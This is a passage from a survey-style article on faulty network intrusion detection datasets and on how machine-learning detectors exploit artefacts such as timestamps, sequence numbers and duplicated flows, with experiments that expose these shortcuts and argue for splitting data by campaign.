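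In the same year, Lanvin and colleagues found faults in the 2017 packet recordings themselves. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* lists out-of-order packets, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, report that duplicates make up about 4.6% of all packets. They also report that the version corrected by Lanvin and colleagues labels 64,185 of Thursday's flows as port scans, while the original and the first corrected version had both labelled them benign. Under those earlier labels, a detector that correctly flagged these flows would have been scored as raising some 64,000 false alarms.

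Lanvin and colleagues report that their corrections significantly changed the performance of supervised detectors. Pekar and Jozsa, by contrast, trained random forests on five versions of the dataset and got high scores on all of them. These findings can be reconciled, since Engelen and colleagues had already seen large changes in individual attack classes while overall accuracy stayed the same. Pekar and Jozsa also warn that a high score can hide flaws in the data.

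They also disagree with the repair of CICFlowMeter. The repaired program ends a flow only after both sides have sent a FIN, which follows the TCP specification, but commercial equipment typically ends it at the first FIN or RST. They argue that this makes the corrected records less like those a detector would receive in use. The repaired program also keeps adding packets to a flow after marking it as finished, so some flows contain more than 100 FIN or RST flags.

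This may have introduced a new artefact. In the Wednesday traffic of the first corrected version, 38,267 of 171,790 attack flows (22%) contain more than two RST flags, compared with 2,512 of 319,216 benign flows (0.8%). Some of the difference could come from the attacks, since a flooded server may reject connections. But a normal connection needs at most one or two such flags, so the extra flags may come from the way the program merges packets, and a model could learn to rely on that.

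Correcting the labels does not remove repetition either. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release. Only 7,695 port-scan flows remained, although corrected versions contain about 159,000 from the Friday alone. Nearly all the denial-of-service flows remained (171,634). These are not exact copies, but they may still differ only in ways that don't matter.

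### Six signs of bad design

Even perfectly labelled traffic can make a poor test if the attacks are too easy to distinguish from other traffic. In *Pillars of Sand* (2022), Engelen, Flood and colleagues inspected 67 attack classes from five datasets by hand. In 41 classes, at least one fault affected more than half of the flows. Another 16 had less widespread faults, and ten had none. The most common fault was repetition, which affected most of the flows in 22 classes. A neural network needed at most 200 examples to distinguish almost any of the attacks from benign traffic with over 95% accuracy.

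In 2024, Robert Flood, one of the researchers involved, led a larger audit of seven datasets. His team described six "bad design smells" in intrusion datasets, adapting the software engineering term "code smell", which means a feature of a program that suggests bad design without proving it.

| Smell | Example | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 request the same web page | Average similarity between flows in the same cluster |
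| Traffic collapse | Password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 targets a closed port, so no guess gets through | Largest share of near-identical pairs in any cluster |
| Highly dependent features | Time-to-live values in UNSW-NB15 reveal the operating system | F1 of a model using only the best single feature |
| Unclear ground truth | ToN-IoT labels routine address lookups as attacks | Share of flows sent to ports used by background services |
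| Wrong labels | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of an intrusion as benign | Share of flows whose label disagrees with their four nearest neighbours |
| Artificial diversity | More than a third of TCP packets in Bot-IoT are retransmissions | Retransmission rate, compared with normal networks |

The team first examined each attack class by hand. They grouped flows with similar destination ports and byte counts in each direction, then picked one flow from each group and found its packets in the recording. They checked whether the label was right, whether the attack had succeeded, and whether groups differed only because of network problems. If one group held more than a quarter of the class, they counted the class as lacking diversity.

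The team developed the automated measures afterwards so that others could check new datasets quickly. Similarity means cosine similarity, which treats each flow as a list of numbers and approaches 1 as two lists become proportional. Pairs that score above 0.95 count as near-identical. The table gives the highest score of any attack class in each dataset. It omits artificial diversity because the team did not score it class by class.

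| Dataset | Similarity | Near-identical pairs | Best single feature | Suspect labels | Background ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ToN-IoT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Bot-IoT | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| CTU-13 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
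| ISCX 2012 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

All seven datasets contain repetition and overly predictive features, while labelling problems vary considerably. These results are for the worst classes, however. For infiltration in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, the best single feature reaches an F1 of only 0.63. The measures can also raise false alarms. Some botnets in CTU-13 use DNS, so a check for background ports flags genuine attack traffic there, and a nearest-neighbour test will flag correct labels if an attack closely resembles benign traffic.

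The team also applied four of the measures to anomaly detection datasets from other fields, most of them built from real data. The measures flagged problems about three times as often in the intrusion datasets. Network attacks themselves could explain part of the difference, since a flood is repetitive wherever it happens. But the manual inspection found many causes unrelated to the attacks.

The clearest example is the attack tool Hulk. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a model can identify Hulk traffic almost perfectly from the initial window size, the amount of data a computer offers to accept when it opens a connection. In CIC-IDS2017, a model trained on this feature alone identifies no Hulk flows. If the window size were part of how Hulk attacks, it should have helped in both datasets.

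A lack of variety can also make a complicated detector look necessary when it isn't. In the CIC-IDS2017 denial-of-service attacks, 97% of the server's replies have a total size within 1% of 11,595 bytes, because the attackers always request the same page. No benign flow has a reply of this size. LUCID, a neural network for detecting such attacks, uses 100 values per flow and reached an F1 of 0.997. Flood's team got the same score from a random forest that used three values per flow: two measures of total size and the duration.

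Most of the random forest's remaining mistakes came from connections that had failed to open, and without those connections it scored 100%. Retransmissions exceed 15% of TCP packets in CIC-IDS2017, where under 3% would be normal, and they make otherwise similar flows look different. This artificial diversity matters because a perfect score would probably make researchers suspicious of the test, whereas 99.7% looks like good work on a difficult problem.

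The overlap between attack classes in UNSW-NB15 is the most troubling finding for claims about unseen attacks. The three most common combinations of packet counts among "exploits" also account for 40% of the flows labelled "shellcode" and "reconnaissance", and many of these flows appear to be the same thing under different labels. Removing one class from the training data may therefore leave near-copies of it in the other classes.

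Researchers rarely check the datasets for these problems. Flood's team reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets, mostly from leading conferences. Almost all the papers used mislabelled or unclear data, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed.

### Staged traffic compared with real traffic

These audits concentrate on attacks, but a detector also has to learn what benign traffic looks like. In *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021) compared the benign parts of UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and ToN-IoT with a day of traffic from each of two real networks, one belonging to an Australian internet provider and the other to engineering departments at the University of Queensland. They converted all the traffic to the same flow format and compared nine statistics, including flow duration, packet size and the number of source addresses per destination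 port.

For each statistic, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between every pair of datasets, which is the average amount the values in one dataset would have to shift to reproduce the distribution in the other. The two real networks were close to each other on most statistics, even though they served different kinds of users and were recorded two years apart. All three staged datasets were much farther from the real networks. CIC-IDS2017 came closest, and its flow sizes largely overlapped with the real ones, but its flow durations did not.

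Some of this gap is due to scale, because a testbed with a few dozen machines cannot produce as many addresses per port as a university network, however carefully its designers imitate users. Two networks are also a small sample. The real recordings had to be free of attacks, so the researchers consulted administrators, ran their own detection software and removed anomalies. This may have made the real traffic look tidier than it was.

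The study did not test any detectors. Its results are mainly relevant to false alarms, because an anomaly detector trained on one of these testbeds has learned a version of normal traffic that matched neither real network. The results do not show that the detector would miss attacks, since an attack might differ from normal traffic in both the testbed and the real networks.

### Newer datasets

Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that the old faults persist, though most of the datasets they examine are a few years older than the audits. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) compared all 39 features of the 46.8 million valid records in CICIoT2023, which contains attacks on smart devices, and found only 21.1 million distinct combinations. The other 54.8% of the records are exact duplicates, so a random split would put many identical records in both the training and test sets. Conflicting labels are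 common between attack types, but only 905 combinations occur as both benign and attack, so the conflicts would barely affect a detector that only has to separate attacks from benign traffic.

*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) reports that in Edge-IIoTset, which covers industrial devices, the way records were written to file reveals their labels if researchers prepare the data as the dataset's documentation recommends. Unlike a time-to-live value, which describes a packet, this clue does not describe network traffic, so it would not exist for a detector connected to a live network.

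*Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) reports that HIKARI2021 has features that seem to act as record identifiers or to result from indexing errors. It also describes HERA, a flow-record generator whose developers wrote it because of the problems with CICFlowMeter. Better software should prevent errors like the TCP appendices, but it cannot add variety to an attack that researchers staged in only one way, or balance the amount of traffic from each type of attack. In CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, for example, Roy and Minu counted 593,576 denial-of-service flows but only 223 from password guessing.

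Datasets in related fields have similar problems. *SoK* (2026) audited 13 public datasets for classifying encrypted traffic, for example by which website someone is visiting, and found two main defects. Flows often take the label of the whole recording, even though visiting one website also triggers connections to others. The makers of some datasets also filtered out too much traffic. Both practices can hide a classifier's failures. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) found that traffic in malicious traffic datasets lacks diversity, and suggests that this may be common when people collect such data by hand.

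### Available shortcuts and the detectors that use them

Even a careful audit can miss labelling errors. Engelen and colleagues examined CIC-IDS2017 more closely than anyone before them, but their corrected version still had about 64,000 port-scan flows labelled benign. A dataset with no known artefacts may therefore not have been inspected carefully enough.

Finding an artefact does not show what a detector has learned either. When one feature perfectly separates an attack from other traffic, a model given 80 features may use that feature, a different one or a combination, and some of the others may reflect how the attack works. Flood's team make the same point about their smells and do not regard them as grounds for dismissing a study.

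An experiment by Flood's team shows how much this can vary. CADE is a detector meant to recognise attack types that were absent from its training data. Its developers tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and included the time of each flow as a feature. Each attack in that dataset took place within a short period, so the time is an obvious shortcut for detecting attacks. Flood's team repeated the test with and without the time feature, on both the original and a corrected version of the data.

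| Unseen attack | Original, with time | Original, without | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On the original data, CADE's F1 for infiltration collapsed when the time was removed, so its near-perfect score had depended on that shortcut. The same shortcut was available in the corrected data, but removing it made no difference to the scores for infiltration or Hulk, while password guessing became undetectable. An audit that reported only the narrow attack periods would have given the same reason to suspect all six scores obtained with the time included, even though the scores for infiltration and Hulk on the corrected data did not depend on it.

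## Experiments that reveal which features a detector relies on

Flood's team tested CADE by deleting a feature, retraining the detector and comparing the scores. Researchers can also find out what a detector relies on by checking whether a trivially simple model does equally well, extracting readable rules from the trained model, or altering a feature in the test data and seeing whether the detector's output changes.

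Any of these techniques would expose the time-to-live rule in the invented lab dataset. A single comparison on time-to-live classifies every flow correctly, and rules extracted from the trained model would contain only that comparison. The other two techniques would produce very different accuracies. Deleting the time-to-live values and retraining shows whether a model can do without them. The retrained model would switch to failed logins, and its accuracy would fall only from 100% to about 95%. To test whether the original model uses time-to-live, the researchers could keep that model and change the attackers' values from 62 to 126. It would then miss every attack, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

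### One comparison per feature

In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) tested a very simple model, OneR (short for "one rule"), on 17 security datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malware. OneR makes a single comparison, such as flagging every flow with more than 500 packets. The team first removed duplicate records and known shortcut features such as addresses, which ruled out the most obvious explanations for a high score. They then fitted one rule to each feature and averaged the predictions of all the rules that did better than chance.

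They scored the rules by AUROC. For a yes-or-no rule, this is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows the rule does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Data | Best single rule | Averaged rules |
|---|---|---|
| USB-IDS-1, denial of service | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, floods from many machines | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Pooled CIC datasets, password guessing | 0.964 | 0.973 |
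| Pooled CIC datasets, floods from many machines | 0.728 | 0.842 |
| NSL-KDD, all attacks | 0.819 | 0.929 |
| UNSW-NB15, all attacks | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| CTU-13, botnets | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the easiest datasets, a neural network can do little better than a single comparison, and it needs very little training data. D'hooge and colleagues found that training on 20% of the records and testing on the other 80% hardly affected performance, and for the largest datasets even 0.1% was enough. Tiny differences in performance between complicated detectors on such data are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

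The attacks in an easy dataset may still be recognisable without artefacts. A flood involves a lot of traffic wherever it happens, so a simple rule about volume could be sound. The feature behind the rule therefore matters more than the score. In USB-IDS-1, that feature was the initial window size, which identified Hulk in one dataset and failed completely in another. The score of 0.999 therefore looks more suspicious than it would if the rule used the number of packets.

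In the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, a single comparison almost perfectly identified floods from many machines, but when the team combined such floods from three datasets, the best rule scored only 0.728. The cut-off that worked on the 2017 data seems to have been specific to that recording more than to floods in general. The team also removed more suspect features from the pooled data, which may explain part of the drop.

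These rules are not usable detectors either. An AUROC of 0.964 could mean a detection rate of 96.4% with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, which is thousands of times higher than the rate Axelsson considered necessary. For port scans in the pooled data, the averaged rules had an AUROC of 0.926, but 31% of their alarms were false.

On CTU-13, OneR's chance-level scores show that no single feature is enough to separate benign from botnet flows, but a combination of features might still do so. For example, if benign flows were either short with few packets or long with many, and attacks were short with many or long with few, neither duration nor packet count would separate them alone, but the two together would do so perfectly. The scores therefore don't support the stronger conclusion of D'hooge and colleagues that no method, however sophisticated, could do well on CTU-13. They reasoned that only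 nine features remained and that their values overlapped almost completely between the two classes.

Simple models can also outperform complicated ones outside network traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2022) compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that searches source code for vulnerabilities, with a linear model that counts runs of three symbols without using their order. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear model found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%, although VulDeePecker had 18 times as many parameters. The AUROC scores were almost the same, at 0.986 and 0.984.

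The dataset helps to explain this, because certain buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program sets aside for some data) occurred almost entirely in one class. Of 116 snippets with a buffer of size 32, 115 were safe. A program can be safe or unsafe with a buffer of any size, so this pattern is an artefact. Arp and colleagues similarly argue that lab-made traffic used in network intrusion detection is often too simple to justify a neural network, and that a simple baseline would have revealed this.

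### Removing features and retraining

The main attacker's address and the separate recording period of each attack type are two obvious shortcuts in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. Roy and Minu removed features from the dataset in groups, which shows what each group contributed. They trained on 80% of the capture files (the original packet recordings) and tested on the rest, repeating this with three random selections of files. The table gives the average macro-F1 in percent.

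| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, protocol details, ports and addresses | 88.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| The same without addresses | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Behaviour only | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 90.6 |

When Roy and Minu deleted addresses, the usual precaution, the models' scores barely changed, even though a single address was enough to identify nearly all the attacks. Either the models had not relied on that address or they got similar information from other fields. All four scores rose when Roy and Minu also deleted the ports and protocol details, and they conclude that these fields had led the models to overfit to the testbed.

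The evidence for that conclusion is weak. LightGBM gained about four percentage points on average, but its score with behaviour features had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across only three selections, so the gain could easily be luck. The random forest and the neural network had the same standard deviation, so most of the variation probably came from which captures ended up in the test set.

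The results for individual attacks are much steadier. With behaviour features alone, LightGBM detected 35.7% of ARP spoofing, and this barely changed between selections. With timestamps added, it detected 99.5%, while the random forest reached only 47.6%, the neural network reached 65.7% and the linear model stayed at 35.5%. A timestamp cannot make the attack itself easier to recognise, so LightGBM must have learned when the attacks took place.

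Decision trees can use timestamps to help detect an attack because they split the data repeatedly. Suppose an attack ran from 2 to 3 pm. A tree can first select the flows that started after 2 pm, then narrow these to the ones that started before 3 pm, and finally split those by packet size. The last split only has to separate the attack from benign traffic in the same hour, which is far easier than separating it from everything else recorded that week.

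A linear model calculates a score of the form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₜt + b,

where the x's are behaviour features, t is the time, b is a constant, and the w's are weights that the model learns. If wₜ is positive, every later flow looks more suspicious than an earlier one. That could have helped a little, since the makers of the dataset began with attack-free traffic. But the last recordings, of DNS beaconing, contain over a million flows, and 99.8% of them are benign. No steady trend fits this sequence. The linear model gave timestamps an average weight of about 0.26, compared with up to 5.92 for behaviour features, and gained nothing from them.

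The neural network did worse with timestamps, mainly because its average detection rate for denial of service fell from 99.9% to 72.5%. The standard deviation of 47.6 points is consistent with two nearly perfect runs and one that caught less than a fifth of the attacks. A shortcut can therefore make a detector's performance vary widely between runs, as well as inflate its score.

With only behaviour features, the nonlinear models still detected nearly all floods and scans, but they missed the 28% of DNS beacons they had detected when they also used addresses, ports and protocol details.

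They also used LightGBM to compare their split by capture file with a random split of individual flows. Attack and benign flows are mixed in 108 of the 126 captures, so a random split puts parts of the same capture into both the training and test sets.

| Features | Detection rate, by capture | Detection rate, random | Macro-F1, by capture | Macro-F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, protocol details, ports and addresses | 80.6% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
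| The same without addresses | 79.7% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Behaviour only | 89.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The random split raised the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points, but macro-F1 did not rise because false alarms also increased. With behaviour features, precision fell from 86.8% to 73.4%. These results fit poorly with the common view that random splits simply inflate scores. However, the two test sets contained different mixtures of traffic, which may explain some of the change in precision.

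The random split raised the score by 14 points when the model had ports and protocol details, and by 5 points when it had only behaviour features. This suggests that the model used ports and protocol details partly to recognise individual recordings. When the model had timestamps, the type of split hardly mattered, because all captures of a given attack came from the same period and a date learned from one capture also worked for the others.

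### Reading the rules of a trained model

Removal experiments require researchers to guess which features to remove. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed a method called Trustee that can suggest candidates. It approximates a black-box model, one whose workings people cannot read directly, with a small decision tree. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on its own training records and treat its verdicts as the correct labels, even where they are wrong.
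2. Draw a random sample of these records, train a decision tree on part of the sample and test the tree on the rest.
3. Find the records on which the tree and the model disagree. Add them to the pool again, with the model's verdicts as labels, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then keep the tree that agrees best with the model.
5. Cut this tree down to a chosen number of branches, keeping those that classify the most records.
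6. Repeat the whole process several times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Step 4 measures agreement as fidelity, which for a classifier is the tree's F1 score computed against the model's predictions instead of the true labels. A tree can have high fidelity and poor accuracy, because it is meant to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

An analyst then reads the tree. If two or three features account for nearly all the verdicts, and none of them has much to do with attacks, the model has probably learned a shortcut. The analyst can delete those features, retrain the model and extract a new tree to see what it relies on next.

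Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data were publicly available, and found shortcuts, other spurious correlations and models that failed on unfamiliar data. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that one shortcut they noted was the TCP timestamp in a dataset of VPN traffic, a clock reading that many computers include in their packets, usually counted from when the machine started. Packets recorded in the same session have similar readings, so a model can use them much like a date.

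A tree can have high fidelity to a model without using the same features. In the invented lab dataset, a tree that flags three or more failed logins would have a fidelity of 0.95 to a model that uses only time-to-live. Trustee would probably still find the right rule, because a tree based on time-to-live would have a fidelity of 1. But if the attacker's window size also separated the two classes perfectly, a tree could use window size and reproduce every verdict of a model that ignored it. The tree and the model would differ only on flows where the two features indicated different classes.

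Pruning can also hide the rule that a model uses for a rare exploit. Floods and scans produce most of the attack records in many datasets, so they tend to occupy the largest branches, and Trustee may cut off the smaller ones. Jacobs and colleagues add that rerunning the method usually produces a somewhat different tree, and that a very small tree may only mean that the problem is easy. They regard a confirmed shortcut as proof that a model cannot be trusted, but they do not conclude that a model is trustworthy because its tree shows no obvious shortcut.

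Linear models are easier to inspect because each feature has a visible weight. Arp and colleagues examined these weights in a study of Android malware detectors. Researchers often collect apps from several stores and label them with antivirus programs. In one large collection, about 80% of all apps came from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus programs came from Chinese stores. A detector can therefore do well by recognising which store an app came from.

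One experiment tested whether a malware detector relies on which store an app came from. The first dataset combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. The second kept the harmless apps but used 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. A linear model was trained on each dataset, using features from an earlier detector called DREBIN. The detection rate was 96.4% on the first dataset and 84.6% on the second, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com was also among the five features that counted most strongly towards a verdict of "harmless".

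The drop in detection is not conclusive on its own, because malware in Google Play may be better disguised, having had to get into a store that most people trust. But better disguise would not explain why a link to the store counted as evidence of harmlessness. The weight given to that link and the drop in detection are more convincing together than either would be alone.

### Altering the test data

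To test whether a detector relies on a particular feature, a researcher can change that feature in the test data without retraining the model. The change must not alter the correct label. Changing the time-to-live value of an attacker's packets is acceptable because the attack would work just as well, but reducing the number of failed logins to zero is not, because the detector's output should then change.

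Arp and colleagues used this approach on programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. The dataset contained solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight competition problems. Many of the programmers pasted a personal template into every solution, including code that the solution never used. When the team removed this unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods dropped by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level. The methods had relied heavily on the templates, but they could also recognise programmers' habits of style when retrained without them.

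Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, found a less reassuring pattern in encrypted traffic. They studied models that train first on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then on a specific task. One, ET-BERT, adapts the language model BERT to treat the bytes in a packet like words. The models had to identify which of 120 websites an encrypted packet belonged to, using a dataset without the opening messages that can reveal a website's name.

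Earlier studies had split individual packets at random between training and test sets, so packets from one connection could be in both. Each side of a TCP connection starts from a random sequence number and counts up as it sends data, so packets from the same connection have similar numbers, while packets from different connections rarely do. A model that has memorised the numbers in a training connection can therefore recognise other packets from it and repeat the label, without using any information about the website.

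Zhao and colleagues tested this by randomising the sequence numbers, the matching acknowledgement numbers and the TCP timestamps.

| Test of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random, nothing altered | 97.4% |
| The three fields randomised in the test packets only | 19.5% |
| The three fields removed from the training packets as well | 52.2% |
| Each connection kept on one side of the split, nothing altered | 28.0% |

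The fall to 19.5% is strong evidence that the trained model relied on these fields. Any sequence number can occur in a real packet, so the altered packets were not obviously strange. The model recovered to 52.2% when it was retrained without the fields, but Zhao and colleagues think some of that performance still came from clues shared by packets of the same connection.

The last row supports them, since keeping connections together reduced accuracy to 28.0% even with all the fields present. But the team had also made that test harder by discarding training packets to give each website equal weight, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

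Another experiment replaced everything ET-BERT had learned from unlabelled traffic with random values and repeated the random-split test. The model scored 97.1%, almost the same as before. It did not need the first stage of training to do well on this test, so its original high score is not evidence that this training had taught it something about encrypted traffic. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that standard practices from language and image processing may suit traffic classification poorly.

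### Masking one field at a time

Removing a suspected shortcut does not always make a model's accuracy collapse. *Bias in the Shadows* reports tests on six datasets of NetMamba, another model that trains first on unlabelled traffic. The researchers masked one group of fields at a time by setting it to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and task | Nothing masked | Addresses and ports | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | TCP timestamps |
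|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021, apps | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3, websites | 99 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| ISCXVPN2016, VPN traffic | 88 | 83 | 88 | 87 |
| SurfsharkVPN, apps | 96 | 94 | 86 | 96 |
| USTC-TFC2016, malware and ordinary apps | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Ransomware, families | 39 | 29 | 41 | 41 |

Masking addresses and ports reduced accuracy on all six datasets, but often by only two or three percentage points. Masking sequence and acknowledgement numbers made a large difference only on SurfsharkVPN. On that dataset, a decision tree lost about one percentage point of accuracy while NetMamba lost ten, so one model can rely on a shortcut that another barely uses.

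The website data came from the same collection on which ET-BERT's performance had collapsed. Several differences could explain why NetMamba's fell so little: it had to distinguish only 18 websites, its test kept whole flows together, and each test masked only one kind of clue. If addresses and sequence numbers each identify the website, masking only one of them can leave performance nearly unchanged. The small drops therefore don't show that NetMamba had learned how the websites behave.

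The masking method also affects accuracy. On ISCXVPN2016, accuracy was 83% when the researchers set addresses and ports to zero but 78% when they replaced them with random values. The researchers attribute such gaps to noise. A drop after random masking may therefore be partly due to the unusual inputs. Small changes in either direction could also be due to chance, since each result is an average of only three samples.

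Other reassessments found larger effects. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that the accuracy of representative models fell by more than 20 percentage points when evaluations controlled for fields that identify a host or session, and for packets of the same connection appearing in both training and test sets.

### When an address or port is legitimate evidence

Features such as ports and addresses can be good evidence. An attacker guessing SSH passwords has to contact an SSH server, which normally uses port 22. A company may have good reason to distrust an address used in an earlier attack against it. Arp and colleagues accept that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and recommend that researchers define a system's objective before judging what it has learned.

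*Bias in the Shadows* similarly argues against deleting every suspicious field. The name of the server a program contacts can help identify an app, but it is an unreliable sign of malware because malware authors can change it. In an industrial network where machines rarely move, even fixed addresses may be useful.

In the ShortcutCatcher study, Zhao and colleagues measured how much this depends on the setting. They trained a random forest to recognise the 120 websites and tested it on traffic recorded later. Its macro-F1 was 59.4%, close to the 61.4% on its original data, and removing features did not improve it. They then altered the addresses and TCP timestamps in the later traffic to imitate a different network. This made the addresses, which had been reliable evidence, misleading, and the score dropped to 9.5%. Removing the misleading features raised it only to 20.5%.

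This defence does not support a claim that a detector recognises unseen attacks in general. A new attacker can use a previously unseen address, and a server can accept SSH logins on a port other than 22. A detector that relies on addresses or port numbers may still be worth running on one network, but its score there is weak evidence that it has learned attack patterns.

The study also offers ShortcutCatcher, a method for finding harmful features without deciding in advance which ones are legitimate. It trains a model, lists the five features that matter most to it, and retrains without each of them in turn. It then tests these versions on a second dataset from a later time or another network, and permanently drops the feature whose removal helps most. It repeats this process and uses a third dataset for the final score. On a small dataset of VPN traffic, a random forest scored 88.0% on its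 original data but 11.0% on later data. Removing the features ShortcutCatcher selected raised the score on later data to 43.7%.

On a dataset of Android apps, the process revealed a previously unnoticed artefact in the packet checksum, a number that helps the receiver detect transmission errors. The phones had left the checksum calculation to their network hardware, so the recording contained unfinished values that were the same for every packet in a flow. The checksum therefore identified the flow, and because the dataset's makers had recorded one app after another, it also helped identify the app.

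No explanation method alone would have shown that this feature was illegitimate. Zhao and colleagues exposed it by recalculating the checksums after changing the addresses, which made the old values useless. If the second dataset had contained the same faulty checksums, they would have passed the test as good evidence.

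## Splitting the data by session, attack campaign or date

ET-BERT could use sequence numbers only because packets from the same connection were in both its training and test sets. A flow record covers a whole connection, so splitting flows at random avoids that problem. But flows from the same attack can be almost as similar as packets from the same connection.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

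Attack tools are repetitive. For example, a password-guessing program may open thousands of connections to one server with the same settings. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* notes that flows from the same attack session have almost identical statistics.

Suppose an attacker uses a tool to guess passwords on Tuesday and again on Thursday, opening 100 connections each day. The tool makes six guesses per connection on Tuesday and two on Thursday. The invented values below show two flows from each day.

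| Flow | Duration | Packets from client | Bytes from client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, first | 9.0 s | 20 | 2,000 |
| Tuesday, second | 9.1 s | 20 | 2,004 |
| Thursday, first | 3.2 s | 12 | 1,310 |
| Thursday, second | 3.1 s | 12 | 1,306 |

A detector that only memorises might store every attack flow in its training data and flag a new flow if its packet count matches a stored flow's and its byte count is within 1% of that flow's. A random split that puts 80% of the flows in the training set would include about 80 from each day. Every test flow would then have dozens of near-copies in the training set, so the detector would catch them all. If the researchers instead trained it on Tuesday's flows and tested it on Thursday's, it would catch none.

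This is leakage, meaning that the training data contain information about the test records that the detector would not have in practice. Campaign hold-out prevents it by keeping all records of one attack run on the same side of the split. Real models are less crude than this detector, but a deep decision tree can do something similar by dividing the training data until each branch covers a single run.

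Leakage also affects detectors that work on short windows of data. If 60-second windows start one second apart, neighbouring windows share 59 seconds of data. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets from industrial control systems, warns that random splits can put one window in the training set and its neighbour in the test set.

A random split measures how well a detector recognises more traffic from attacks it was trained on. The result could be useful to a company in the middle of a long attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the detector would recognise the next attack, even one of a familiar type.

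### Holding out whole campaigns

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, João Campos first reproduced the near-perfect scores in the literature with random 70/30 splits and ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. A random forest with default settings reached an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017 with the 70/30 split, the same as in an earlier study, and 0.999 with cross-validation.

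Campos then switched to a procedure developed for predicting operating-system failures. For each attack campaign, he trained the model on all the others and tested it on the one left out. He applied this to UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and the version of CIC-IDS2017 corrected by Liu and colleagues. He removed address features and some others that could reveal the labels.

Public datasets rarely mark where one campaign ends and another begins, so for some attacks Campos used calendar days instead. When every attack of a given type took place on one day, holding out that day removes the type from training. He dealt with this partly by merging similar attacks. In CIC-IDS2017, for example, five denial-of-service tools became one class with five campaigns, and password guessing over SSH and FTP (a file-transfer protocol) became one class with two. The model therefore had to recognise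 each tool after training only on the others in its class, which is harder than recognising a second run of the same tool.

The table shows the best result on each of the three related datasets when the model only had to separate attacks from benign traffic. XGBoost, like LightGBM, combines many decision trees.

| Dataset | Best model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
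| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.596, and the model missed more than half of the attack flows. Besides changing the split for the stricter test, Campos tuned the models, limited their trees to ten levels and trained them on fewer benign flows. The best random forest scored only 0.519, but its score was still rising with depth, so a deeper one might have done better. Some of the drop may therefore come from the models' settings, and some from having to recognise unfamiliar tools.

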